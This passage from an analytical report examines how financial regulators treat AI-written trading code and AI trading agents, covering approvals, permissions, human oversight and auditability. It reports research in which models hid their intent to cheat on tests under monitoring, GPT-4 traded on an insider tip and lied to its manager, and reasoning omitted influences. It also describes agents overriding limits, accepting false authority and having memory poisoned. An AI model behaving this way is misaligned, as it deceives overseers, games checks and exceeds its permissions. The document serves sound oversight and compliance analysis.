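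### Drafting code, changing live code and placing orders

The duties depend on what the AI may do without human involvement. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior official at the US brokerage regulator FINRA, distinguishes two kinds of agent. Software development agents write, test and debug code, while trade execution agents analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out transactions. A development agent that can also release its own code falls between the two.

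| | AI drafts code and a person releases it | An agent changes live code | An agent places orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trading algorithm under EU rules | The finished program | The program, and arguably the agent | The agent and any program it uses |
| Approval | A designated person authorises the release | The same duty, so the agent cannot release a material change alone | Needed before first use and after each material change |
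| What the firm must test | The version it will release | Every materially changed version | The agent's behaviour over many runs |
| Order limits, live monitoring and kill functionality | Required | Required | Required |

A tool that drafts code normally falls outside ESMA's definition of an algorithm, because it finishes its work before trading starts. That changes if an agent detects rising volatility at 11:00 and edits the live program to halve its order size. The agent has then decided the quantity of the next order, and it should not matter that it did so by editing code. A firm could call the agent a development tool, but ESMA's definition also covers strategies that only influence how another algorithm sets its orders.

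When an AI agent places orders, its instructions are part of the algorithm. Adding the sentence "avoid losses before the end of the month" could alter its trading more than retraining it overnight would. The firm should therefore put changes to the agent's instructions, language model and tools through the same approval process as changes to code. If an outside supplier updates the language model without notice, the firm may be running an algorithm it has never tested.

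Permissions matter as much as approvals. A coding agent that can edit every file might raise an order limit because the limit keeps blocking its strategy. FMSB accepts that its reassurance about current AI would no longer hold if firms embedded AI in the control layer. A firm should store its limits where the agent has no write access. Telling the agent to ask before changing a limit is a weaker safeguard. The AFM notes that agents have already accepted false claims of authority, so an agent might raise a limit after receiving a false message that risk management had approved the change.

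In the United States, the broker's market access controls apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Ruppert stresses that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI.

### The gap in American bank guidance

The bank model-risk guidance in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which produces an odd result when AI writes the model.

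An American bank might use a language model to write a new formula for forecasting volatility. The formula is an ordinary statistical model, so the guidance covers it if it is complex enough, but the guidance does not cover the language model. This may not matter much if the bank adopts one formula a year, because a validator can check it thoroughly. If the system writes a new formula every night, the bank learns more from validating the procedure that produces the formulas than from validating each formula, as with nightly retraining. But the guidance does not cover this procedure, because it is a generative system.

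A language model might instead write a set of fixed trading rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude such rules from their definition of a model, so SR 26-2 would cover neither the program nor the language model that wrote it, even though the program could trade millions of shares. The market rules would still apply to the program's orders, but they do not require anyone to check whether the strategy makes sense.

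In April, the OCC (2026) promised that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman separately called for a review of whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which noted that such a request imposes no new rules. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December.

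*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, based on unnamed sources, that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while attorneys general want Congress to take firmer action.

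The OCC's framework for examiners, issued in November, partly fills the gap, although it creates no duties for banks. According to Morrison Foerster, it describes two forms of human control: a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and a human on the loop, who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, how autonomous the system is and how much the system does.

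Applied to trading, these factors suggest that a person should approve each code release (in the loop) but only supervise orders, stepping in when needed (on the loop). A bank can usually delay a new strategy by a day, but nobody can approve 500 orders a second. The OCC kept a person in the loop for the framework itself, which it prepared with the help of AI before a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

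The framework also suggests that a bank could document, before deployment and after each material change, what an agent may do, which data and systems it may use, and when a person must review or suspend it. For a coding agent, the document might allow it to edit forecasting code and run backtests, but not to change order limits or release a version. The bank's access controls can enforce both restrictions.

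### What other regulators have said about agents

FINRA has said the most about AI agents at brokers. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's annual oversight report first discussed their risks in December 2025. In a post on those risks, Ruppert says agents may act without approval, exceed the user's authority, or pursue a badly designed reward in ways that harm investors or markets. They may also reason in so many steps that outsiders struggle to trace the result, which makes them hard to audit. The post creates no new requirements.

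A year later, FINRA returned to the subject. It wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

The Bank of England is concerned about possible collusion between agents and about their effect on the wider financial system. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because advances in AI might disrupt markets sooner than feared. The UK's FCA has said that it does not plan separate rules for AI and will rely on its existing ones.

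Singapore's MAS went further by including agents in its October 2026 guidelines. ESMA's briefing reaches trading agents through its broad definition of algorithmic trading.

The AFM wants authorities to define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale. It also suggests that agents might one day trade directly with each other, outside existing exchanges. The system they use to do so could then count as a trading venue and need authorisation under MiFID II.

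### Whether readable code explains the trading

Code written by AI has a real advantage over a neural network that chooses its own orders. Suppose a program learns that a large bid helps it to sell. In a network, that plan is spread over thousands of weights. In code, it might look like this:

```
if position > 0:
    place_bid(4000)
    sell(100)
    cancel_bid()
```

A compliance officer can see what is wrong by reading the code, without Shapley values. An investigator can also compare two versions line by line and find exactly when the rule appeared. A manager who had approved those four lines could hardly claim not to know what the algorithm did.

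The advantage shrinks when the code calls a learned model. A line such as `p = model.forecast(market)` is easy to read but doesn't show how the model produces its forecast. A reader can also understand every line and still miss a fault, as with the daily average in the earlier example.

The volume of code is a bigger difficulty. A system that writes 40 candidate strategies a night, each 300 lines long, produces 12,000 lines, which would take a careful reviewer 40 hours to check at 300 lines an hour. Reading only the three strategies with the best backtest results would take three hours, but those strategies may have ranked highest because mistakes in their code inflated the results.

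Reviewers will miss some faults. If 5% of 250 releases a year contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 60% of them, about five faulty versions will go live each year. The firm can estimate the catch rate by planting faults, as it can with its monitoring staff.

A better solution is to reduce how much code people have to read. The firm could limit each strategy to 20 lines built from functions that staff have already tested. If those functions can only read data from before the current moment, the model cannot make the daily-average mistake. These limits are partly meant to restrict what the system can discover.

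A second language model can review the first model's code and may find faults that people overlook. It may also miss the same faults as the first model, especially if both learned from the same text. Under Article 11 of RTS 6, the second model cannot replace the person who must review a material change. Tests may also miss faults when the same model writes both them and the code. For example, if the model misunderstands how an exchange handles a partly filled order, it may write faulty code and a test that the code passes.

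### Whether an agent's written reasons are reliable

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act and explain their actions afterwards. An agent might record that it sold because "momentum is fading and the position is large". This text is another output of the model and may leave out what drove the decision, even though it looks like what a supervisor wants and takes almost no effort to produce.

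*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested whether models disclose what influences their answers by adding hints to questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about trading.

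Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests stop early. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements heavily, the model kept cheating but mostly hid its intent. They therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

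A trading firm could create the same problem without training a model. Suppose ten of the 100 strategies a system proposes profit by misleading other traders. Compliance staff find this disclosed in the written reasons for six of them and reject those six. The other four have innocent explanations, and if the system learns from what staff accept, it will propose more like them. Staff should still read the reasons, because an admission is valuable evidence, but they should not treat the lack of one as a sign that a strategy is clean. They should also test how the strategy behaves.

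A trading agent's explanation of a trade can differ from the reasoning behind it. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had the language model GPT-4 manage the portfolio of a simulated company that was under pressure to perform. The model was told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received a tip about an unannounced merger, it often bought the shares. It then told its manager that it had acted on market trends or similar grounds, while its private notes referred to the tip.

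The experiment does not measure how often this would happen at a real firm, because the researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model and newer models may behave differently. Even so, it shows why a firm should keep the agent's working notes and the messages it received, as well as its final report.

Even an accurate account of the agent's reasoning may rest on false information. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted malicious instructions in the stored memory of agents that trade cryptocurrency. An agent with a corrupted memory could make harmful transfers while treating them as consistent with its original goals. Its written reasons would be coherent but refer to events that never happened. To detect this, an investigator needs a copy of the memory as it was when the agent made the transfer, with a record of where each entry came from.

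The firm can test an agent's stated reason for a trade by changing the facts and running the agent again. Language models often choose among possible answers at random, so one rerun is not enough. Suppose an agent says it bought because of a news report. If it buys in 80 of 100 reruns with the report and in 30 of 100 without it, the report clearly affected the decision but does not fully explain it, because the agent sometimes buys without the report.

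This test requires the same version of the language model, with the same instructions, memory and data. If the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier has withdrawn that version, the firm can no longer repeat the decision and may have only the agent's own account of it. If a language model instead wrote the strategy as ordinary code, the firm can store that code and run it without the model.
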